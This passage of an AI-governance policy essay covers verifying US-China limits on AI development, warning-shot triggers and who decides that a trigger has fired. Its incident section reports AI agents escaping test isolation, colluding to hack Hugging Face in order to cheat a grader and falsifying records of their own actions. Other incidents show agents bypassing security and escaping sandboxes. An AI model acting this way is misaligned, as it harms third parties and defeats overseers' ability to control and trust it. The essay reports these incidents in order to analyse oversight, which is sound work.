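A chip registry records who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Two governments could confirm that inspectors had found, say, 98 percent of a random sample of registered chips in the right places, but not that the registry was complete. Registries need no new technology, and IFP wants the US export-control office to build one from chipmakers' sales records. That would help the US more than China, which would want its own way to check the entries. Chips could also report their locations by exchanging timed signals with several servers. But a well-resourced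 attacker could extract a chip's secret key and use it to fake the reply, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so this method needs better protection against tampering.

Data-center inspection is the best milestone available now. MIRI judges that inspectors could start counting chips, looking for tampering and setting up cameras almost immediately. Both governments would know whether each had completed twelve visits, at a day's notice, to sites chosen by the other. The visits would show how many chips a site had, though not necessarily what the chips were used for. Each government would also want to exempt its military sites, and a long list of exemptions would leave many places to cheat.

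Monitoring of chip use is meant to fill that gap. Metering a data center's power draw can help detect training, which tends to produce large synchronized peaks that ordinary use does not. Inspectors can re-run a random sample of the logged work on trusted machines to see whether the results match. Confidential computing, a security feature of some recent chips, lets agreed code examine private data and reveal only the answer to a question. IFP says that none of the technologies for verifying how chips are used is mature, and that it is an open question whether power meters would still work if an operator disguised training as ordinary use.

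The AI verification field is tiny, with barely 50 people worldwide on IFP's optimistic count. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton counts about 15 full-time engineers and estimates that total spending on technical research for international verification has been less than £15 million. He runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops verification tools, so he has an interest in more funding. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own pilot, which re-runs work from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing. At Lucid's site, a government-funded red team, which plays the attacker, controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes.

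Harack is more optimistic about what already exists. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown that organizations can inspect a piece of code together and then run it on each other's private data without revealing the data. Harack thinks this approach could work at scale today for commercial models, but he is not confident that it would withstand a determined American or Chinese effort to break it. For state secrets, he suggests a neutral data center that both sides oversee. He estimates that a complete system would take a few years. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the 2025 report on which his article builds, gives a similar estimate for rules on AI in data centers, if governments make a serious effort.

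A suitable milestone for chip monitoring would be passing a test that both states designed. They would have to choose what it covers. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) distinguishes checks that chips are only running approved, finished models from checks that training stays within agreed limits. Training limits are probably harder to check, so the parties may be able to verify a complete halt to training at monitored sites before they can verify a milder limit, even though the milder limit is easier to accept. Plan A would start with the simpler checks, which Lui warns against relying on too heavily, and add verified training later.

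Amodei wants evaluators embedded in every frontier company, but their presence would be a weaker milestone between rival states. Both states could confirm that the evaluators had arrived, but it would be harder to confirm that the company had shown them everything important. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic suggest that the arrangement is practical at a willing company, though MIRI thinks AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' methods. IFP proposes placing staff from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation inside American companies. Their reports would inform Washington, but Beijing would have little reason to trust them unless the staff also answered to China.

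### Promises that depend on verification

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. It wants several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions. It also accepts that detecting a violation, though easier than verifying compliance, is much harder for AI than for other technologies, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo.

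Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it does not propose answers. Its promise to pause is also a weak trigger because it depends partly on what competitors do. If every company took the same position, they would all wait for another to stop first, even with working verification. They would need a common start date or an order from their governments. Anthropic has at least promised to help develop the verification systems, and outsiders can judge how serious it is by how much it spends on them.

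Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) is skeptical of the proposal, which it interprets as a conditional, collective pause that would need both the United States and China. It finds no uniform standards for verification and no independent body to carry it out. It also predicts that AI will go through several generations while governments negotiate. American companies' work on classified military networks would make inspection even harder.

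The Fudan University researchers also question Anthropic's motives. The company confidentially filed to sell shares on 1 June, published its proposal three days later, and released two new models on 9 June. The researchers describe its willingness to take part in a pause as vague. Their criticism of the wording is fair, but releasing new models was consistent with Anthropic's condition that others pause too, since nobody else had. They also argue that thousands of startups and university laboratories make a global pause unachievable. That argument is weaker for now, because few of them have enough chips to train a frontier model, but it will strengthen if the necessary compute keeps falling.

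IFP wants governments to prepare verification before deciding whether they need limits. It wrote its August 2026 report after more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. IFP does not think the evidence yet justifies a slowdown. But it fears that without better verification, governments could only enforce an agreement by intrusive means such as shutting down data centers, which would in practice pause development rather than pace it.

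The report recommends that the United States and China use their AI dialogue to prepare verification measures together, starting by discussing which technologies each would use and whether to inspect each other or let a third party do it. This is a modest request, but the September agreement apparently did not include it, since Xinhua's summary does not mention verification.

IFP's other recommendations might make China reluctant to cooperate. They include tightening chip controls, spying more on Chinese AI companies, and trying to extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years. IFP argues that a longer lead would give Washington more leverage and more time to manage the risks. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the United States wanted to verify an agreement only after making sure China was far behind.

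### Keeping verification unready

A government that opposes limits can accept this kind of trigger and then make sure it never fires. It can leave the research unfunded, demand a higher detection rate each time engineers meet the old one, or refuse inspectors the access they need and then complain that they found too little. Outsiders would have trouble telling such obstruction from neglect. Milton attributes the current lack of work to a reluctance to go first and an assumption that somebody else will do it, neither of which requires bad faith.

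Governments could disagree about the result of even an honest test. Suppose testers hide 20 mock training runs and inspectors recognize 16, or 80 percent. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 percent. If inspectors visited every 25 days, their chance of catching the 60-day run in time would then be between 68 and 85 percent. A government that wanted limits could say that the system had met the standard, while its rival could say that it might not have.

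In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration later refused to complete ratification without better verification, although many seismologists thought distant instruments could already check the limit well enough. In 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site in the Joint Verification Experiment. The two countries agreed on new inspection rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after they signed it.

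One reply to the objection is to start with coarse limits that existing methods can check. The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China cap how many gigawatts of new data centers they build. Satellites can detect sites of that size and the heat they give off, and inspectors could visit them and account for the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that verification is probably feasible even if states need it very soon, given enough political will and some help from the countries under inspection.

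A power cap would limit only the largest projects. The 4,800 chips in the earlier example would draw perhaps 7 megawatts, less than 1 percent of a gigawatt. A 60-day run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the rough estimate for Claude Mythos, would need about a hundred times as many of the same chips and most of a gigawatt of power. So the cap could slow growth at the frontier, but it would not stop smaller runs or limit what companies do with the data centers they already have.

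American and Soviet negotiators accepted a similar compromise in 1963. They could not agree on how many on-site inspections a complete test ban would need, so they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. Both countries then carried out more tests underground than they had carried out in total before the treaty.

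Coarse limits would also change who benefits from delay. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, suggests in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centers turn back on. Companies that wanted to use their chips would then have a reason to fund verification research, whereas they gain from underfunding it if limits start only when the tools are ready.

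The other reply is to test verification tools jointly on a schedule. Milton wants Britain to help set up international experiments in 2027, and notes that Britain ran mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without exposing secrets. IFP suggests a competition in which teams run small clusters of chips, make mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team did. IFP concedes that no competition would match a real attack by a major power.

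Before such a test, the two governments should fix the number of mock violations and the pass mark, such as 16 out of 20, so that neither can reinterpret the result afterwards. A published budget would make underfunding easier to spot, and a deadline could limit how long either side stalls. Both governments should also help build the equipment. IFP admits that American involvement could make other governments trust the tools less, but thinks speed probably matters more than international support. That may be right for a first prototype, but limits that China is supposed to accept cannot depend on a tool it does not trust.

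## Crises and warning shots

Governments will pay for inspectors and verification tools only if they think they may one day need limits, and most do not think so yet. Many people who work on AI policy expect that only a shock will change governments' minds. None of the main roadmaps names a disaster as its trigger, but several leave room for one. The MIRI stages advance as political will grows, and Plan A begins when two governments decide to stop racing. An AI accident that frightened both governments could prompt either change.

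The political scientist John Kingdon made a similar argument about domestic policy in the 1980s. He argued that big changes tend to come when officials face a problem they can no longer ignore, have a worked-out solution at hand, and sense that political conditions favor acting. A disaster supplies the problem, but someone has to prepare the solution beforehand, and political conditions may be unfavorable.

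### Five steps from an accident to a treaty

For a warning shot to produce binding limits, five things have to happen in order: an event occurs, someone discloses it, investigators attribute it to AI, governments take it as a sign of worse to come, and they have a response ready. If each step had a 70 percent chance once the one before it had happened, all five would happen about 17 percent of the time. The 70 percent figure is invented, but the example shows how someone could find every step likely and still doubt that warning shots will lead to binding limits.

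A warning shot that moves a roadmap to its next phase may never occur. Harm from AI could grow so gradually that no single incident stands out. When Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines in April 2026, most of the world hardly noticed, though it would once have sounded like science fiction. The first unmistakable disaster could also be too large to recover from. An AI system hiding its aims would have good reason to avoid smaller failures that might give it away.

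Disclosure depends largely on the company that built the system, which usually holds the evidence and has the most to lose. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got into a data portal at Australia's national health statistics agency after security measures had blocked it. OpenAI noticed only in August and told the Australians on 10 September, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a program from China's state broadcaster, CCTV. At a hearing that month, Senator Andy Kim worried that companies may never report many such incidents, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026).

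Investigators may then be unable to show that AI was responsible. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and it would be harder still to show that an AI system had helped someone design a virus, because the virus might bear no trace of the help. Governments could also disagree about whether an attack by a person using AI is an AI incident or an ordinary crime committed with a new tool. For example, a witness at the same hearing described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system pointed the attacker toward the network that runs the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

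Even when everyone agrees on what caused an event, officials can treat it as a defect in one product, or draw the opposite lesson from the one advocates of limits hoped for. A government that suffers an AI-driven attack may conclude that it needs more AI to defend itself. Officials who want limits but have no draft to work from will probably adopt whatever is easiest before public attention moves on.

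### What past disasters produced

The table lists well-known shocks and the international measures that followed.

| Shock | International result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Moscow-Washington hotline; partial nuclear test ban | 8 months; 10 months |
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | Voluntary safety reviews | 3 years |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 28 months |
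| Chernobyl reactor explosion, 1986 | Two binding conventions, on notification and assistance | 5 months |
| SARS epidemic, 2003 | Revised health regulations with stronger reporting duties | 2 years |
| Fukushima reactor accident, 2011 | Voluntary action plan | 6 months |
| COVID-19 pandemic, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, without the United States | 5 years |

These are famous cases rather than a random sample, so they cannot show how often a shock leads to a treaty. They are more useful for comparing what governments already had in place when the shock came.

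Chernobyl is the strongest case for the theory. The explosion spread radioactive material across much of Europe, and workers at a Swedish power plant detected it two days later, before the Soviet government had admitted anything. The cause was obvious, and several countries had contaminated farmland. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had nuclear experts and lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member. IAEA members adopted conventions on early notification and emergency assistance on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion.

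The agency's earlier documents help explain the speed. It had published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, so negotiators had texts to turn into law and finished their drafts in less than four weeks. But the conventions only set out how states can ask for help and require them to report accidents that could affect other countries. They put no limits on reactors. A binding treaty on reactor safety followed in 1994, which relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. The fastest success on the list therefore corresponds to the first phase of an AI roadmap, in which states exchange information, rather than to a later phase that sets limits.

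The Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl. The International Atomic Energy Agency and its experts were still in place, and nobody disputed the cause. Switzerland proposed an amendment to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have pushed operators to bring old reactors closer to new safety standards. The United States opposed it, and at a conference in February 2015 the parties could not agree on the amendment and adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Fukushima had contaminated neighboring countries less than Chernobyl had, and governments with many old reactors did not want to pay for upgrades.

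The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, released very little radiation, and the United States could correct the failures with its own rules. Other countries sent observers and improved their training, but saw no need for a treaty. The accident did lead American power companies to set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and after Chernobyl that body became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators. A small shock can therefore speed up the response to a larger one, if people use the time in between.

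The ozone hole fits the theory less well than its fame suggests. Scientists had proposed in 1974 that CFCs were destroying ozone, and governments had signed a framework convention two months before researchers reported the hole. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later wrote that negotiators left the hole out of their discussions because nobody had yet proved what caused it. Public alarm about the hole probably helped the negotiations, but so did the prospect of substitutes for CFCs. COVID-19 did far more harm than anything else in the table, yet negotiators took more than three years to finish an agreement with no means of enforcement, while the United States and China argued over where the virus had come from.

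In these cases, shocks led to binding agreements most readily when an international body already had the necessary expertise, the cause was clear, the damage crossed borders, a solution was available, and the major powers stood to gain from it. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, and the main powers are competing. But the test ban followed the missile crisis even though the crisis met few of these conditions. It did no damage across borders, and no international agency drafted the treaty. The same danger had frightened both leaders, and neither needed an investigation to confirm it. This may be the more relevant precedent for the United States and China, since only two governments would have to agree at first, but it would require an AI incident that frightened both.

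### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It launched thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in an isolated environment. Instead, many found a way to communicate, and hundreds worked together to break into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

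The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on their test, though nobody had told them to attack anyone. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve, and they were looking for clues about how an automated grader would score them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that group. The agents were wrong about the grader, so the attack did not improve their scores.

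The agents often recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. A few refused. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small, successful tests of this. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents wanted to deceive the grader and were not thinking about people.

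The disclosure step was slow. An internal OpenAI team had seen agents communicating without permission in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what this meant. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed the connection on 21 July. The first accounts suggested one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The public learned the real scale on 26 August.

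OpenAI dates the first unauthorized message between agents to 12 May, 106 days before the full account appeared. If a similar incident happened at the start of the last three months of Gan's timeline, governments might not learn how serious it was until those months were over.

Attribution was easier than it is likely to be next time, because the developer had kept records and admitted responsibility. If someone had run the same kind of agents on a freely downloadable model, there might have been no developer with records to check. The investigators also relied on the agents' reasoning to work out why the agents acted as they did. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, told the Senate hearing that one OpenAI model had already produced reasoning last year that people could not fully understand. He said researchers have no reliable way to monitor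 such systems.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and Hobbhahn used the same term at the hearing. But an official could reasonably draw a more comforting conclusion from OpenAI's own findings, that one company had left its safeguards off. The company had not applied the protections it uses for its public products. In later tests, those protections made the model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

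That interpretation is harder to defend given the incidents at other companies. Anthropic had reported agents that escaped isolated environments to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Investigators have not settled whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern. The terms of their work at OpenAI excluded that question, as well as how the behavior arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse.

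### What the incident changed

The clearest effects were at OpenAI. It quarantined the main model involved, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release, and began requiring monitoring of its more capable models during tests. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI said the abilities of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, were a separate reason for some of these measures. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays from the pause, but by September Astra was setting records on mathematics tests.

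The White House at first said only that it was monitoring the incident, Revell (2026) reported on 23 July in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. By then, members of Congress had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities force a company to shut down a model, according to TechNews' *OpenAI 代理失控釀網攻,白宮提「AI 強制關閉」法案* (2026). The proposal came very quickly but addressed a different problem. Hugging Face had cut off the agents on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alarms led it to investigate. No official could have ordered a shutdown in time, because none knew there was anything to shut down. A duty to monitor tests and report incidents would have been more useful.

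In August, politicians in both parties criticized the administration's limited response, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue*. The Senate hearing on 30 September, ten weeks after the disclosure, was still about whether new laws were needed. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that slowing down would help China. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

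The closest thing to a binding limit may come from a court. On 29 September, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, Liu reported. The group is seeking an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

Other developments are harder to credit to the incident. In mid-September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all said AI development should slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that they did so after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a dire warning about AI. Amodei's first essay on pacing cited the attack, but Anthropic had already called in June for the option of a coordinated slowdown. The incident probably strengthened a case the companies were already making. It may also explain why the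 White House Accord mentions keeping models from hacking into other systems.

The United States and China reached their agreement after the incident, but it is not clear that the incident caused it. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society told CCTV that the two governments had accepted an incident channel in principle in May. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that fear of catastrophic AI risks had put the subject at the top of the leaders' September agenda. The attack must have contributed to that fear, and it may have helped turn a vague understanding into a formal one. Neither government agreed to limit its own companies.

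China's domestic measures also have other explanations. Xi spoke at an AI conference in Shanghai, held from 17 to 20 July, where the government presented two new initiatives, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. The conference ended the day before OpenAI admitted its role. In September, China published the third version of its AI safety framework, which says that AI is showing a "self-accelerating trend" that could raise questions of human control. Earlier versions came out in September 2024 and September 2025, so the timing looks routine. The framework has covered loss of control since its first version, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026).

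### Would a rival believe it?

A Chinese official who wanted to doubt the incident would have had several reasons to do so. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, complained that OpenAI chose the outside investigators, what they could examine and which data they received. The three investigators spent six days at the company and looked at events from 26 June to 13 July, although the activity had started earlier and continued afterwards. They could not run the unreleased model that powered about 95 percent of the agents. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on an OpenAI model to analyze it, and that model had taken part in the incident. According to Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, the investigators warned that this could weaken their findings.

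The best reason to believe the story is that the victim, Hugging Face, told part of it first, announcing the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Hugging Face also had its own records of the attack. It studied them with a Chinese model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, because leading American models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and refused to help. Hugging Face ran the model on its own computers, so Zhipu would not have seen the evidence, and China supplied no investigators.

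Chinese commentators generally accepted that the attack had happened and argued about its meaning. On 22 July, a columnist for Global Times, a state newspaper, described it as an unprecedented loss of control and credited the Chinese model with coming to the rescue. The columnist also accused OpenAI of using its admission to advertise its new model's skill at finding security flaws. The column exaggerated the Chinese model's role, since Hugging Face's security team had contained the intrusion before using the model to review what had happened, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks*.

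*Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who said that the case showed the value of open models and international cooperation, and that technology restrictions could not solve global risks. This suited China's existing policy. State media increasingly present open models as an answer to an American "AI Iron Curtain", according to *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (China Economic Review, 2026). *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (AsiaOne, 2026) described fears among some Americans that safety restrictions on American models would drive customers to Chinese ones, so for some, an attack by badly controlled AI became an argument for looser controls.

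Other Chinese reactions were closer to what advocates of limits want. On 29 August, the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily treated the attack as a real security problem and considered how defenders could recognize and contain agents that work together. By October, CCTV was discussing the Hugging Face and Australian incidents at length and comparing the danger of AI to that of nuclear weapons. But its examples were American, so a viewer could easily have concluded that American companies were the problem.

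Beijing was more hostile to the proposed remedy than to the evidence. On 14 September, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the American executives' calls to slow down. Guo replied that fearmongering, confrontation and unfair competition would only hinder global governance, Xinhua reported. Amodei had also described China's AI as a potential threat to American security, which made it easy to see his proposal as a way to hold China back.

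A rival can also treat an accident as a reason to go faster. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that Americans were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. If each country has to have its own accident before it believes in the danger, the second country must first build systems capable of causing one.

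China may soon have a warning shot from one of its own models. Thorbecke reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its isolated test environment during a cybersecurity test. DeepSeek's founder co-wrote a paper warning that agents can behave in untrustworthy ways. Such evidence would probably do more to persuade Beijing than another report from California, because Chinese researchers could examine the models themselves.

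These doubts would grow if an incident triggered obligations. No one lost the right to train a model because of the Hugging Face attack, so Beijing had little reason to claim that OpenAI had staged it. Under a treaty that halted training in both countries after a serious accident, a government that was falling behind could exaggerate a small incident or even provoke one. The country in the lead would want to hide a real accident, and could suspect that every accident its rival reported was a trick to make it stop training.

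### Preparing without waiting

Some people who expect warning shots want to draft agreements for them now. Governments have only a short time to act after a shock, too little to design inspections from nothing, and the first plausible explanation of an event often becomes the accepted one. The best argument for drafting early is the IAEA's guidelines before Chernobyl. Officials settled for voluntary rules in 1985, then accepted similar ones as law a year later, after the accident.

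However, the draft has to be proportionate to the crisis. A break-in by AI agents at a company's servers was unlikely to persuade any government to adopt the MIRI treaty's ban on large training runs. For smaller events like this, governments also need narrower agreements they could sign, such as a duty to report incidents within days or to monitor dangerous tests. If a worse accident followed, they could add to the existing system, as nuclear operators did between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

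Skeptics reply that a plan built around a warning shot can become an excuse to do nothing until one arrives. They expect many of the likely disasters to fail as warnings. If AI helped cause a pandemic, society might respond by using more AI to develop vaccines. Armies that saw AI-controlled drones defeat a larger force would want their own. An attack on a power grid during a war would turn people against the enemy, and few would blame the technology. Campaigners who present every minor incident as the decisive warning may also find that nobody listens when a serious one comes.

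The Hugging Face incident supports both sides. It passed the first three steps and led to safeguards, a bill and a Senate hearing within about ten weeks. But it did not lead the United States or China to limit the training of advanced models, even though the developer had called it a warning to the world. The harm may have been too small for a fair test, since OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data and the agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face. However, an incident large enough for a fair test would also be much more dangerous, and nobody can choose its size in advance.

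Both camps could support preparing for a shock as long as governments do not postpone other work until it happens. A crisis trigger would also be safer if its automatic consequence were small. After a serious incident, the developer could be required to preserve its records and let experts from both countries examine them within days, but any limits would require a separate decision. A government would gain little by staging an accident that led only to an inspection of its own companies. It could still try to hide an accident, so developers would have to preserve records of dangerous tests before anything went wrong.

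## Who decides that a trigger has fired

Someone with authority must judge the records of a dangerous test to decide whether a trigger has fired. A treaty could give that authority to each state separately, to both states jointly, to an international technical body, or to an automatic rule that acts on a measurement. These options require different evidence, and different parties can block a finding under each.

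### Four kinds of judge

A state that decides for itself whether a trigger has fired can use everything it knows, including intelligence it would never show a rival. Other states can't block its finding, but they don't have to accept it. In 2014 the United States declared that Russia had broken the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by testing a cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 with the dispute unresolved. Plan A and the Venice statement both leave a lot to national judgment, so either could end in the same kind of standoff.

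If both states must agree that a trigger has fired, each has a veto and needs enough evidence to be persuaded. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited it. The two countries had a joint commission to handle such complaints, but the Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space and did not admit the violation until 1989. Unlike the radar, a model's ability to do research can't be seen in satellite photographs.

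An international technical body needs access to the model, staff who can test it, and permission to see results that the developer considers secret. A state can block the body by refusing access or, if governments vote on the experts' report, by winning the vote.

An automatic rule depends only on a measurement, such as a date or a count of chips, so whoever controls the measurement can block it. Drafters can also make a consequence automatic by requiring a vote to prevent it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could report a serious breach to the United Nations Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore only help the sanctions return. But governments still had to decide that Iran had broken the deal. Britain, France and Germany reported a breach in August 2025, and the sanctions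 returned a month later, though Russia and China declared them void.

### Two testers and one model

Suppose two states each have a team that separately tests the same model to see whether it has crossed a capability threshold. Each team detects a real crossing 80 percent of the time, and raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time when the model has not crossed the threshold. Assume for now that the teams' errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance that the other makes it too.

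If the treaty requires both teams to report a crossing, they detect 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of real crossings and raise false alarms on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of models that have not crossed. If either report is enough, a real crossing goes undetected only when both teams miss it, so detection rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96 percent, but false alarms rise to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 percent. The last column of the table assumes that one in ten of the models they test has really crossed.

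| Rule | Real crossings detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team alone | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Both teams must report | 64% | 1% | 88% |
| Either team may report | 96% | 19% | 36% |
| Two of three teams must report | 90% | 3% | 78% |

If either report alone can fire the trigger, nearly two out of three alarms are false, and a government that had to stop its best company could truthfully say that the alarm was probably a mistake. Requiring both reports avoids this problem but misses more than a third of real crossings. The teams could test again three months later, which would raise the share detected to 87 percent if the new errors were unrelated to the old ones, but three months could be too long to wait on Gan's timeline.

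The model under test will usually belong to the leading state, whose companies reach a threshold first. If an alarm stops only models above the threshold, the trailing state can keep working until its own models reach it. The leading state would then want the treaty to require both teams' reports before an alarm counts, because false alarms would reduce its lead and its own team could prevent any alarm by withholding its report. The trailing state would want either report to be enough, so that its team could halt a rival's best model.

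These preferences reverse if an alarm freezes everyone's development at its current level. The leading state keeps its lead in a freeze, so it can accept an alarm that is easy to trigger, while the trailing state wants a veto. Fear of the technology could also outweigh concern about who leads. A leading government that expected a missed crossing to end in disaster might accept 19 percent false alarms to get 96 percent detection.

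### When errors match or reports are false

Independent errors are an optimistic assumption. Both teams might use the same published tests, or the model might hide the same ability from both. If their errors always matched, the second team would add nothing, and every rule would give 80 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms. For cases in between, when each team reports a crossing with probability *p* and the correlation between their reports is *r*, the chance that both report one is

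*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With a correlation of 0.5, requiring both reports gives 72 percent detection and 5.5 percent false alarms. The false-alarm rate is more than five times the rate calculated for independent reports. If either report is enough, detection falls to 88 percent and false alarms to 14.5 percent, compared with the calculation for independent reports.

The teams could make their errors less alike by designing their tests separately and keeping the tests secret from each other, but they would then disagree more often. With independent errors, two honest teams split on 32 percent of real crossings, compared with 16 percent at a correlation of 0.5. Treaty drafters who want more independent opinions should therefore expect many split decisions, and should not take every split as a sign that somebody is lying.

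Governments or their testing teams may cheat. When the treaty requires both reports, a government can tell its team never to report a crossing, and detection falls to zero. When either report is enough, a team that always reports a crossing can halt its rival at will. A team that suppressed half of the crossings it found would cut the chance that both teams report a crossing from 64 to 32 percent, and it would take many tests to tell that team from a careless one. The teams could submit sealed results before seeing each other's, which would stop a government from tailoring its answer to its rival's. They could also keep full transcripts for others to regrade. Neither measure would stop a team from testing badly on purpose.

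A third team helps more. If two of three must report a crossing and all are honest, they detect 90 percent of real crossings with about 3 percent false alarms. If one state's team always answers no, the other two must both report, and the rates return to the two-team case's 64 percent detection and 1 percent false alarms. If it always answers yes, only one of the other two must report, and the rates return to 96 percent detection and 19 percent false alarms. A dishonest team can still distort the result, but it can't block or raise an alarm on its own.

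A third team that both states accept would be hard to find. Britain's AI Security Institute has the experience, but Britain is an American ally. Each state would also have to accept that its rival and the third team could together outvote it on its own best model.

### A declaration by the World Health Organization

Governments have given this sort of independence to one outside judge, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO). Under the International Health Regulations, the director-general decides whether a disease outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern, meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. An expert committee advises and the affected country gives its view, but neither has a veto. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox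 although committee members had opposed it by nine to six.

Tedros was more cautious in January 2020. The committee met on 22 and 23 January to consider the new coronavirus and split about evenly, and he did not declare an emergency. There were fewer than 600 confirmed cases, nearly all in China. Some members thought it was too early for an all-or-nothing declaration. Tedros then traveled to Beijing, reconvened the committee on 30 January, and declared the emergency that day. By then there were about 7,800 confirmed cases, and the virus had reached 18 countries outside China.

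Known cases rose more than tenfold during the week's delay, but the declaration itself changed less than one might expect. An independent panel later judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, and found that most countries waited through February instead of acting on the declaration. WHO's recommendations in an emergency are not binding. Governments probably tolerate an independent judge partly because they have to do so little in response to its findings. A body whose finding automatically halted AI training would face much heavier pressure before each decision, if states agreed to create it at all.

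The all-or-nothing choice that the experts complained about is easier to fix. In 2024 WHO's members added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". An AI treaty could instead add a lower one, a provisional alert that required only more testing. A divided panel could then issue that alert rather than wait a week. But neither kind of alarm binds a country that leaves. The United States rejected the 2024 changes and has since quit WHO.

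### Findings by the nuclear agency's board

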